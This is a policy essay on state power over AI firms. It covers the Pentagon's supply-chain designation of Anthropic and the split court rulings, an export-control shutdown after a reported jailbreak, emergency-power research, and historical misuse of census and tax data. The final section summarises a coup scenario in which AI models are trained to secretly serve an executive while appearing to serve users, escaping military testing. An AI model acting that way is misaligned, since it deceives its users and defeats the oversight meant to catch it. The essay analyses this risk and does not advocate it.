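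| Military supply-chain law (2010), 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Protect military systems from sabotaged electronics | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | Exclude a supplier from purchases for such systems | Federal district courts |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Protect civilian agencies as well | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

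The Pentagon invoked the two supply-chain laws against Anthropic on the same day. The laws look nearly identical, but one refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person", and that difference later decided which side won in each court.

### The contract and the ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are not in dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military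 used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of the company's own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered surveillance and decisions about killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions about killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

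Hegseth was defending a serious principle, that elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how a country fights. There was also a practical worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that his department would have to call them in real time for an exception. The company had offered exceptions as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would see the required call as giving the company a veto.

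Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

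Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought these threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. They conflict less than she suggests, since the supplier of an essential product can be a risk if it might withhold the product. But forcing Anthropic to supply more of its model would have been an odd response if Hegseth really feared that the company would sabotage it.

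It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act threat would have worked. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without the two limits fell under either exception. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide, but the threat still gave him some leverage and required almost nothing of him.

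### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator began dropping Claude within days.

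Michael signed a four-page memo on the risk later, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. Under the 2010 law, Hegseth first had to consult his officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also required a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures anyone had considered, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors.

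Hegseth's post went much further than either law. The 2010 law covers purchases for sensitive military systems, and the D.C. Circuit later noted that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude for other customers. Amodei wrote on 5 March that the formal designation would leave the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. Customers could not be sure of that in the first few days, and more than a hundred businesses contacted the company to ask how the government's actions would affect them.

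The Pentagon needed no special power to end its agreement with Anthropic, and doing so would have cost the company at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic, as a litigant, estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a fraction of that would be far more than the contract was worth. The emergency power therefore let Hegseth threaten a much larger loss than an ordinary customer could.

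### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. A ruling in one case does not settle the other, and headlines about the company "winning" or "losing" often don't identify the case.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend it |
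| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

Lin's March injunction also stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It only restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. According to the district court, the government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. The government later asked the appeals court to wait for the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

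The April order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows how deference works. The judges called the legal questions novel and difficult, accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, and did not say who was likely to win. They decided on the balance of harms, weighing what they called a "relatively contained" financial loss for Anthropic against a suspension that would have made the military keep an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. They also agreed to hear the case quickly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

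In August, Lin ruled against the government on almost every claim. She held that the designation and the wider bans were retaliation for speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. She also held that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk, which requires an adversary. By then the government had given up one of its main arguments. Michael had warned in his memo of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a battle, but the evidence showed that the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

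On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). This was accurate, because Lin, the federal judge, had ruled on the 2010 law, and the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation three weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. He reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would refuse a lawful military one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's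 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas did not dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law, whose wording he considered narrower.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract terms it dislikes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The article goes further and argues that a software company could now qualify because it can cut off customers who don't pay or send out updates. Officials would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for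 a "clean break" over a slower review of each use of Claude, so that test may not stop many designations.

This is close to Dwarkesh Patel's warning about vague terms in AI laws. Congress didn't write the word "manipulate" for AI, but if a secretary can interpret it broadly and judges resolve doubts in his favour, he can do more than Congress may have intended.

The majority also excused Hegseth for skipping procedures. The judges reasoned that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed his decision, according to the company's petition as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If courts apply that reasoning widely, procedural safeguards will protect companies least when an official has already made up his mind.

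On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the split between the judges makes a rehearing more plausible.

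### Security, punishment or bargaining

The government's case for removing Claude from military systems is better than Lin's ruling might suggest. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check as it would check hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A customer who can't see inside a model has some reason to worry if the supplier that trains it disapproves of some of the customer's missions.

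The specific incidents behind the worry are weaker evidence for it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two that persuaded the majority. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, the government said that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. In the California case, Michael described a conversation in which an executive questioned Claude's use in an operation to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

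The two courts disagree about the government's motive, although they had much the same facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its actions. The D.C. Circuit found no connection and attributed the actions to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. One way to compare the accounts is to ask how well each motive predicts what officials did.

| What happened | If officials feared for military systems | If officials wanted to punish a critic |
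|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems | Expected | Expected |
| It had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy | Expected | Surprising |
| Hegseth announced the designation before Michael dated his memo | Possible in an emergency | Expected |
| Hegseth banned contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Michael wrote that a deal was "very close" on 4 March | Hard to explain | Possible, if the punishment was already public |

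The ban on unrelated business is the most telling entry, because software that a contractor uses to schedule supermarket deliveries can't sabotage a weapon. Michael's memo also supports Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's hostile manner in the press as a factor that raised the risk. The years of cooperation, which the D.C. Circuit emphasised, are evidence against Lin's view, but they came before the company publicly refused a demand from this defence secretary.

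A third motive fits most of the record at least as well. Officials may have wanted unrestricted use of a very good model and made the strongest threat available to get it. That would explain the deadline, the choice of two incompatible threats and the continued bargaining. We would expect this of a racer, who needn't care about Anthropic's opinions as long as the company gives way. If so, the D.C. Circuit was right that the contract drove the decision, but the government still used a law against sabotage to win a commercial negotiation.

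Removing Claude from military systems looks like a defensible security decision reached through a poor process, but the wider ban looks like misuse. Messages between Hegseth's office and the White House from the days before the deadline would help show how much of the ban was punishment and how much was bargaining. Comparing Anthropic with other suppliers would also help. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the announcements, and if its models also refuse some requests, the government would need to explain why only Anthropic's refusals amounted to a supply-chain risk.

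Most outside briefs supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from retired military officers, former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Dean Ball joined Patel and the Institute for Progress in another. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute filed one for the government. Many of the company's supporters have an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors, so the number of briefs is weak evidence of which side is right on the law. Ball's support is more informative because he had worked for this administration and does not favor AI regulation.

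### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, after a reported jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. The company and the government then negotiated a fix, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if that person is in California, so Anthropic could not have complied with the rule about foreigners just by blocking users abroad. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship, and checking millions of passports would take months, so the quickest way to comply was to shut down access for everyone.

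Nationality is also a poor guide to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, while a German hospital testing its own defences is no threat to the United States. Export controls are designed to decide who receives a technology, but this product needed a repair. No federal law clearly allowed officials to take an unsafe model off the market until its developer had fixed it, so they used export controls, which would work immediately but had effects much broader than the problem.

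The case for acting quickly is still reasonable. Only the developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers, and until it does, anyone who knows the trick can use it. An order also gives the developer a strong reason to put the repair first. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, once there was a fix, as a steward would.

But a shutdown takes a model away from both defenders and attackers, and its benefit depends on how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do with other models. Officials should have wanted a careful test of that, but CAISI's evaluation apparently had little influence, *Transformer* reported. Because the administration was feuding with Anthropic, it is also possible that some officials wanted to hurt the company and welcomed a security problem that justified doing so.

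Some facts count against that explanation. According to the California court, American agencies had been discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model since April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Anthropic was also not the only company affected. The government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although postponing a release is milder than shutting down a model that customers already depend on.

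The technical findings would be better evidence. If the jailbreak unlocked serious abilities that no rival model offered, the order was probably a clumsy attempt at safety. If officials knew of equally serious jailbreaks in competing models and left those models online, the order would look selective. The terms for lifting the controls matter too. Requiring Anthropic to fix the flaw and prove the fix worked would fit the safety explanation, while requiring a concession on military contracts would show that officials had used the flaw as leverage. The known facts better fit a clumsy safety measure, and misuse is a suspicion with little direct evidence.

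No court tested any of this, and a lawsuit might not have helped in time. Lin ruled quickly in the Pentagon case, but her injunction still came 17 days after the complaint, and she delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could appeal. The June controls lasted only 18 days. Judicial review does little to restrain an emergency order that ends before a judge can rule, especially when the statute behind it limits review. Ball would rather have Congress set the procedure by statute.

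### What other countries' emergency powers show

Two disputes involving one company and one administration can't show how emergency powers usually turn out, but the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied the question across many countries. In *Emergencies* (2022), they note that about nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions meant to help governments cope with disasters, and they test whether those provisions do help.

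Bjørnskov and Voigt compare constitutions by how easily someone can declare an emergency and by how much extra power the executive then gains. They combine this with data on natural disasters, which are useful for the purpose because governments rarely cause an earthquake to get more power. In simplified form, they estimate an equation such as

deaths = a + b · (extra powers) + c · (severity of the disaster) + other factors.

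Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, in disasters of the same severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers saved lives. They also found that human rights suffered more after disasters in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies, and autocracies restricted civil and political rights the most afterwards.

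The researchers did not expect the result on deaths. They prefer the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, and so pay less attention to the rescue. That is an interpretation, since the equation does not measure officials' intentions. Countries also choose their constitutions, and the same conditions, such as weak hospitals and a history of unrest, might lead a country to adopt strong emergency powers and also cause more deaths in floods. A regression can remove the influence of those conditions only if the researchers can measure them. The finding about rights is easier to accept because it requires fewer causal steps, but it has the same weakness.

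Applying the findings to AI takes more caution. Everyone can see a flood, but the public may have to take an official's word that a model is dangerous, which makes a pretext easier to find. On the other hand, an order against one company's product restricts far fewer people than a curfew does. The American constitution has no general emergency clause, so the powers used in 2026 came from ordinary statutes, which Bjørnskov and Voigt's measure of constitutions does not capture. Their work is a good reason to doubt that more emergency power reliably means better protection, but it can't be used to estimate how often officials will misuse the Defense Production Act or export-control letters.

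## How institutions come to serve purposes they were not built for

Congress wrote supply-chain laws to keep sabotaged products out of government systems, but Hegseth used them against Anthropic in a quarrel over contract terms. This was arguably repurposing, which means using an institution, its data or its powers for an end other than the one it was created for. When repurposing happens through a series of small extensions, people call it mission creep. Testing bodies and compute registries are too new to have much of a record, but censuses and tax offices have a long one.

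Scholars of surveillance use a narrower term, function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The system ends up doing a different job through steps so small that nobody stops to debate them. Koops argues that creep differs from innovation because the people making the change have not acknowledged how much it matters. An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that this treats creep as an exception, when designers build algorithmic systems to take on new functions and we should expect somebody to use that flexibility. The objection also applies to capacity that planners chose because it would be useful in many scenarios.

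Koops's definition doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a wartime law that lifts a protection overnight. The following list of routes includes them.

| Route | What changes | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Legislators permit a use that they used to forbid | A majority of the legislature |
| New reading of an old law | Officials decide that existing words cover the new use | Agency lawyers, and judges if somebody sues |
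| Data sharing | A second agency gets records that the first one collected | The heads of both agencies, or their common superior |
| New leadership | A willing official replaces one who refused | Whoever appoints the official |
| Crisis | The government suspends a limit because of an emergency | Often the executive alone, at least to begin with |

One route often opens another. The US census went through four of them between 1941 and 1943.

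### The census and Japanese Americans

Before the 1910 census, President Taft issued a proclamation promising that the answers had nothing to do with taxes, the army, jury service or law enforcement, and that answering could harm nobody. The census existed to produce statistics, and people were more likely to answer honestly if they believed him. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009), the confidentiality law of the time protected only business data. During the First World War, officials used individual answers to track down men who had not registered for the draft, and argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law. In 1929, Congress extended legal protection to individuals' answers.

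Ten years later the FBI proposed a law that would let it and military intelligence read those answers. William Lane Austin, the census director, organised opposition, and Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation, but a suspicious House committee held it up until the United States entered the war. In March 1942 Congress passed the proposal as part of the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the commerce secretary to give other agencies any census record for use in the war.

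The information the Census Bureau supplied about Japanese Americans included block-by-block data, which showed officials where they lived in seven western and southern states, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. In 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the bureau decades later, told LAist that the figures "revealed no one's individual identity", though they did show which blocks to search. A 1929 law protected each person's answers, but officials could find a whole group from a table of counts. The same gap in protection caused a dispute in 2004, when news reports revealed that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by zip code, according to Fordham University.

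The bureau also disclosed names. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while investigating reported threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau released information on 79 people within seven days. Seltzer took the speed as a sign of "a well-established path", the news site HeraldNet reports. The speed is only suggestive, since a clerk could copy 79 names in an afternoon, and the researchers found no record of names released for anywhere else. The 1942 act made the disclosure legal.

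### Contact tracing in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded who had been close to whom. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data was purely for contact tracing. By January 2021, nearly four in five residents were taking part.

That month another minister told parliament that the police could already obtain the data, because Singapore's criminal procedure code lets them demand information relevant to an investigation. They had done so once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not had the code in mind when he gave his assurance. The code was older than the app but already broad enough to cover its data. Balakrishnan's assurance failed much as Taft's promise had, because neither was binding.

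The government had a fair argument for police access, since it would be hard to tell a murder victim's family that the police had decided not to look at records that could identify the killer. Within a month parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison. The new law allowed a use that the minister had ruled out, but it also set the first legal limit on that use. Participation continued to rise, though this is weak evidence of restored trust because people soon needed the app or a token to enter a shopping centre. The government shut the system down after the pandemic and deleted nearly all the data.

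### Terrorist-financing rules and charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for banks and financial regulators. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, at first mostly by drug traffickers. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, it added rules on terrorist financing, including one that governments should make sure terrorists could not misuse charities. Al-Qaeda had in fact raised money through charities. In 2006, the FATF issued guidance that these measures should not disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable work.

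The FATF cannot pass laws, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. The risk of being listed gives governments a reason to regulate charities and a respectable justification for doing so. In July 2020 the anti-money-laundering office in Serbia's finance ministry asked banks for the account records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human-rights groups. Officials said this was part of assessing the risk that terrorists could exploit the sector. United Nations experts objected that the government was using the law to intimidate its critics. The choice of names makes that plausible, though a real assessment would also have needed a list of names to start from.

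Banks harmed charities without any such motive. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banking, such as delayed transfers. A bank earns little from a small charity in Somalia and risks a large fine if any of the money is diverted. The harm was a side effect of the rules, not repurposing, but it hindered the charitable work that the 2006 guidance was supposed to protect. The FATF has since told countries to keep their measures focused and proportionate to the risk.

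### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds people's addresses and incomes to collect taxes. In 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax files against his opponents, Congress tightened the confidentiality rules. Section 6103 of the tax code now forbids disclosure except for listed purposes, including criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the person's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In a ruling covered by FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement*, Judge Indira Talwani noted that this protection helped persuade noncitizens to file returns, which bring in tens of billions of dollars.

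In April 2025 the government signed an agreement to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Several IRS officials quit over it, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). That summer ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289.

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that in nine out of ten successful matches, the IRS compared names and taxpayer numbers without checking the address ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS sent all the matched addresses to a single ICE employee. It later estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the people whose addresses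 it disclosed, or up to about 2,400 people, had defective entries of this kind.

Three lawsuits followed, and the courts answered different questions in each.

| Case | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent | Is the agreement lawful as written? | Probably, the D.C. Circuit held on 24 February 2026 |
| Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS | Was the matching procedure lawful? | A judge blocked it on 21 November 2025, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the block on 8 September 2026 |
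| Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent | May ICE use what it has already received? | A Massachusetts judge said no on 5 February 2026; the First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 7 October |

The statute's wording strongly supports the government's case for the agreement. It says that the IRS "shall disclose" information after a valid request, and it leaves names and addresses out of the most protected category, as Thomson Reuters reports from the government's brief. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reading in February and refused to limit the number of requests because Congress had not done so. In a brief published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), 115 members of Congress argue that the section was meant to protect all taxpayers' confidentiality and encourage them to comply voluntarily.

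The D.C. Circuit's second ruling is consistent with its first. The agreement repeated the legal conditions, but the agencies then ran a procedure that ignored two of them. It did not require a real address or restrict the data to people working on each case. The court found that the agencies had automated the review of the records without individual checks, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The court also warned officials that wilful disclosure carries civil and criminal penalties. In Massachusetts, Talwani had feared that ICE would misidentify people. The First Circuit judges worried more broadly that the government's reading of the law could let it go after nearly anyone's returns, according to Manganis (2026) in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

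### Two limits that held

Congress let the wartime census provision lapse in March 1947, which restored the 1929 protections. Later that year the Federal Munitions Board asked for confidential data on manufacturers. The agencies involved, including the Justice Department and the budget office, consulted at length and agreed that the Census Bureau would release a company's data only if the company consented. In 1948 the tax authorities asked for a cannery's census return, and the bureau proposed the same condition. Charles Sawyer, the new commerce secretary, wondered whether refusing other departments was good government practice, but he eventually signed.

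An expiry date and an existing statute did much to protect confidentiality. The bureau also needed companies to answer truthfully, which gave them leverage that the Japanese Americans on the Secret Service's list did not have. Anderson and Seltzer found that even during the war, the Commerce Department hesitated to give the Tennessee Valley Authority figures that a trade association had gathered, because it feared criticism from the industry. The authority withdrew its request.

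The companies' influence was not always enough to keep their records confidential. The Bureau of Mines had also promised confidentiality, but the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers wanted its records on oil companies. They relied on a 1942 law intended partly to spare businesses from answering the same questions twice. It let one agency give data to another that could demand the same information under threat of criminal penalties. The lawyers argued that their subpoena power met this condition, and in 1958 the bureau had to let them see the records. In 1961 the Supreme Court also refused to protect copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files. Congress effectively overturned that decision the following year.

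In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the IRS, the US tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. The staff of a congressional committee later found no evidence that the IRS had singled these people out for audits.

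The limit held because two officials refused to cooperate even though they could lose their jobs, and planners cannot count on that. It also held only at that point, as a special IRS unit had been keeping files on political groups since 1969. In 2025, the officials who objected to sharing data with ICE resigned, and the exchange went ahead.

### How often it happens

We know about these cases because something went wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often institutions are repurposed. Four bad outcomes would be 10 per cent of 40 comparable institutions but 0.1 per cent of 4,000, and nobody seems to have counted how many such institutions there are.

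A sample that gave a rate would have to start when institutions were founded, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could list every government database and emergency power that ten countries created between 1950 and 1990 and draw 300 at random. They would write down each one's purpose and limits from documents of the time, then follow it for 30 years. The yearly rate would be

repurposings ÷ (institutions × years observed).

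If they found 45 repurposings in those 9,000 institution-years, the rate would be 0.5 per cent a year. An institution would then have about a 14 per cent chance of being repurposed over 30 years, assuming the risk is the same every year. They should also record failed attempts, because an institution that nobody tried to misuse is poor evidence that its limits work.

Hidden cases would still make repurposing look rarer than it is. The Census Bureau had no record of the 1943 request, which the two historians found in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They documented nine wartime disclosures of business data, but letters from a budget official list at least 31 requests in the first 96 days under the new rules. If researchers can find only a third of repurposings, the true rate is three times what they observe. Choosing notorious cases makes repurposing look more common than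 it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

There is little systematic research on how this happens. *Creep and normalisation*, a criminology article, calls the study of how extraordinary powers spread into other areas of criminal justice "underdeveloped". Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on emergency constitutions comes close to the design such research needs, since they did not choose countries because of their scandals. But they measured deaths and rights after disasters, not what officials used each power for.

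Official counts of how officials use a power can provide partial evidence that it has come to serve a different purpose. The Patriot Act of 2001 wrote into federal law a type of warrant that lets investigators search a home and tell the owner later. Supporters presented the act as a defence against terrorism, but only 51 of the 11,129 requests for these warrants in the 2013 fiscal year concerned terrorism. The count includes every request that year, not just selected examples of misuse. However, the act had allowed these searches for any federal crime from the start, and people looked up the figures because they already suspected a problem.

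### Conditions that recur

In most of these cases, officials could search the data by person. Census forms carried names, TraceTogether records led back to registered users, and the IRS could look up a taxpayer by number. The block counts had no names, but they were still harmful because Japanese Americans lived close together. Removing names from a database therefore protects a scattered group better than a concentrated one.

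The number of people who had to agree also mattered. The commerce secretary could approve a wartime request for census records himself, whereas the Munitions Board had to satisfy several agencies in 1947. An earlier dispute fits the same pattern. A census adviser recalled in 1914 that a commerce secretary had ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to a regulator in the same department. The director refused, and the cabinet sided with him.

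Secrecy kept objectors away in 1943 and let the Singapore police use, for several months, a power that most users did not know about. But many government databases are searchable by name, under one minister and closed to the public, and most of them may never have been misused. Without the sample described above, we can't tell how much these conditions raise the risk of misuse.

The last condition is that nobody who has been injured can sue. ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout* reports that victims can claim $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure of their tax data. But they have to know about the disclosure, and an immigrant whose address has gone to ICE has good reason to stay out of court. Organisations sued instead. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reports that the IRS replied that the lead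 organisation had not shown any direct effect on its core activities. If the judges had agreed, the case could have ended without a decision on whether the disclosures were legal.

The lawsuits also revealed facts that the agencies had not volunteered. The government admitted the address errors in notices to the three courts about six months after the disclosures. The list of 79 names from 1943 did not become public until 2007.

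## What happens if the state is denied the capacity

If the state never builds a testing office, a registry or a file of incident reports, nobody can repurpose them, just as the Secret Service could not have got 79 names from the Census Bureau if the bureau had never recorded them. But AI companies would still own the models that the office would have tested. Whether the public is safer without the office depends on what those companies would do with less oversight, and on what the government could still do without it.

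A small sum with invented numbers shows what we have to compare. Suppose that without new capacity there is a 6 per cent chance that an AI company seriously abuses its power over the next decade, and a 4 per cent chance that the government uses AI to abuse its own. Building the capacity cuts the risk from companies to 3 per cent but raises the risk from the government to 6 per cent. If an abusive government does k times as much harm as an abusive company, building is better when

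3 + 6k < 6 + 4k, or k < 1.5.

Two people who agree on every probability can disagree about whether to build the capacity if one thinks a government and a company would do equal harm and the other thinks a government would do twice as much. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities or harms. This comparison also leaves out the chance that a president and a company abuse their power together.

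### Four balances of power

In the table below, a state has strong capacity if its officials can find out what AI developers are doing and act on what they learn. AI companies are strong if everyone else depends on a few of them for the best models and the compute to run them. In all four cases, the state still has an army, a police force and a tax office.

| | Weak AI companies (many, easy to replace) | Strong AI companies (few, hard to replace) |
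|---|---|---|
| **Strong state capacity** | The state can check the companies. Only courts, legislators and voters can check the state. | Officials can test and block models, and companies can refuse work and go to court. Neither check works if the two sides cooperate. |
| **Weak state capacity** | Customers can check a company by leaving it. Nobody may notice a dangerous model, but nobody has much control over the others either. | Companies can hide what their models do and bargain with officials who need them. The state can still threaten or ban, but it does not know much about what it is banning. |

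Cancelling a testing office does nothing to weaken AI companies. Someone who distrusts power in general would probably want both the companies and the state to be weak, and this would weaken only the state. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that the AI industry is already concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia's chips accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. In the United States, then, the realistic alternative to a capable state is an ignorant state facing strong companies.

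Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power as one actor or a small group using power acquired through AI to disempower most people, with a result so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This definition applies equally to governments and companies. Voters can remove a government if elections still work, which is a reason to worry less about the state. But a government can cancel or rig elections, and no AI company can do that by itself yet.

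### Company leaders as plotters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to seize a country with AI's help. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's central worry is that AI could do their work without ever refusing an order.

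For a company, the plot might go as follows. A chief executive replaces engineers, who might object or talk to a journalist, with AI systems that obey him. He has those systems train the next model to serve him secretly while appearing to serve its users, and each model trains its successor to do the same. Eventually the armed forces buy drones built or run by one of these models. Military testers find nothing wrong, either because their own AI is weaker than the company's or because they cannot see how the company trained the model.

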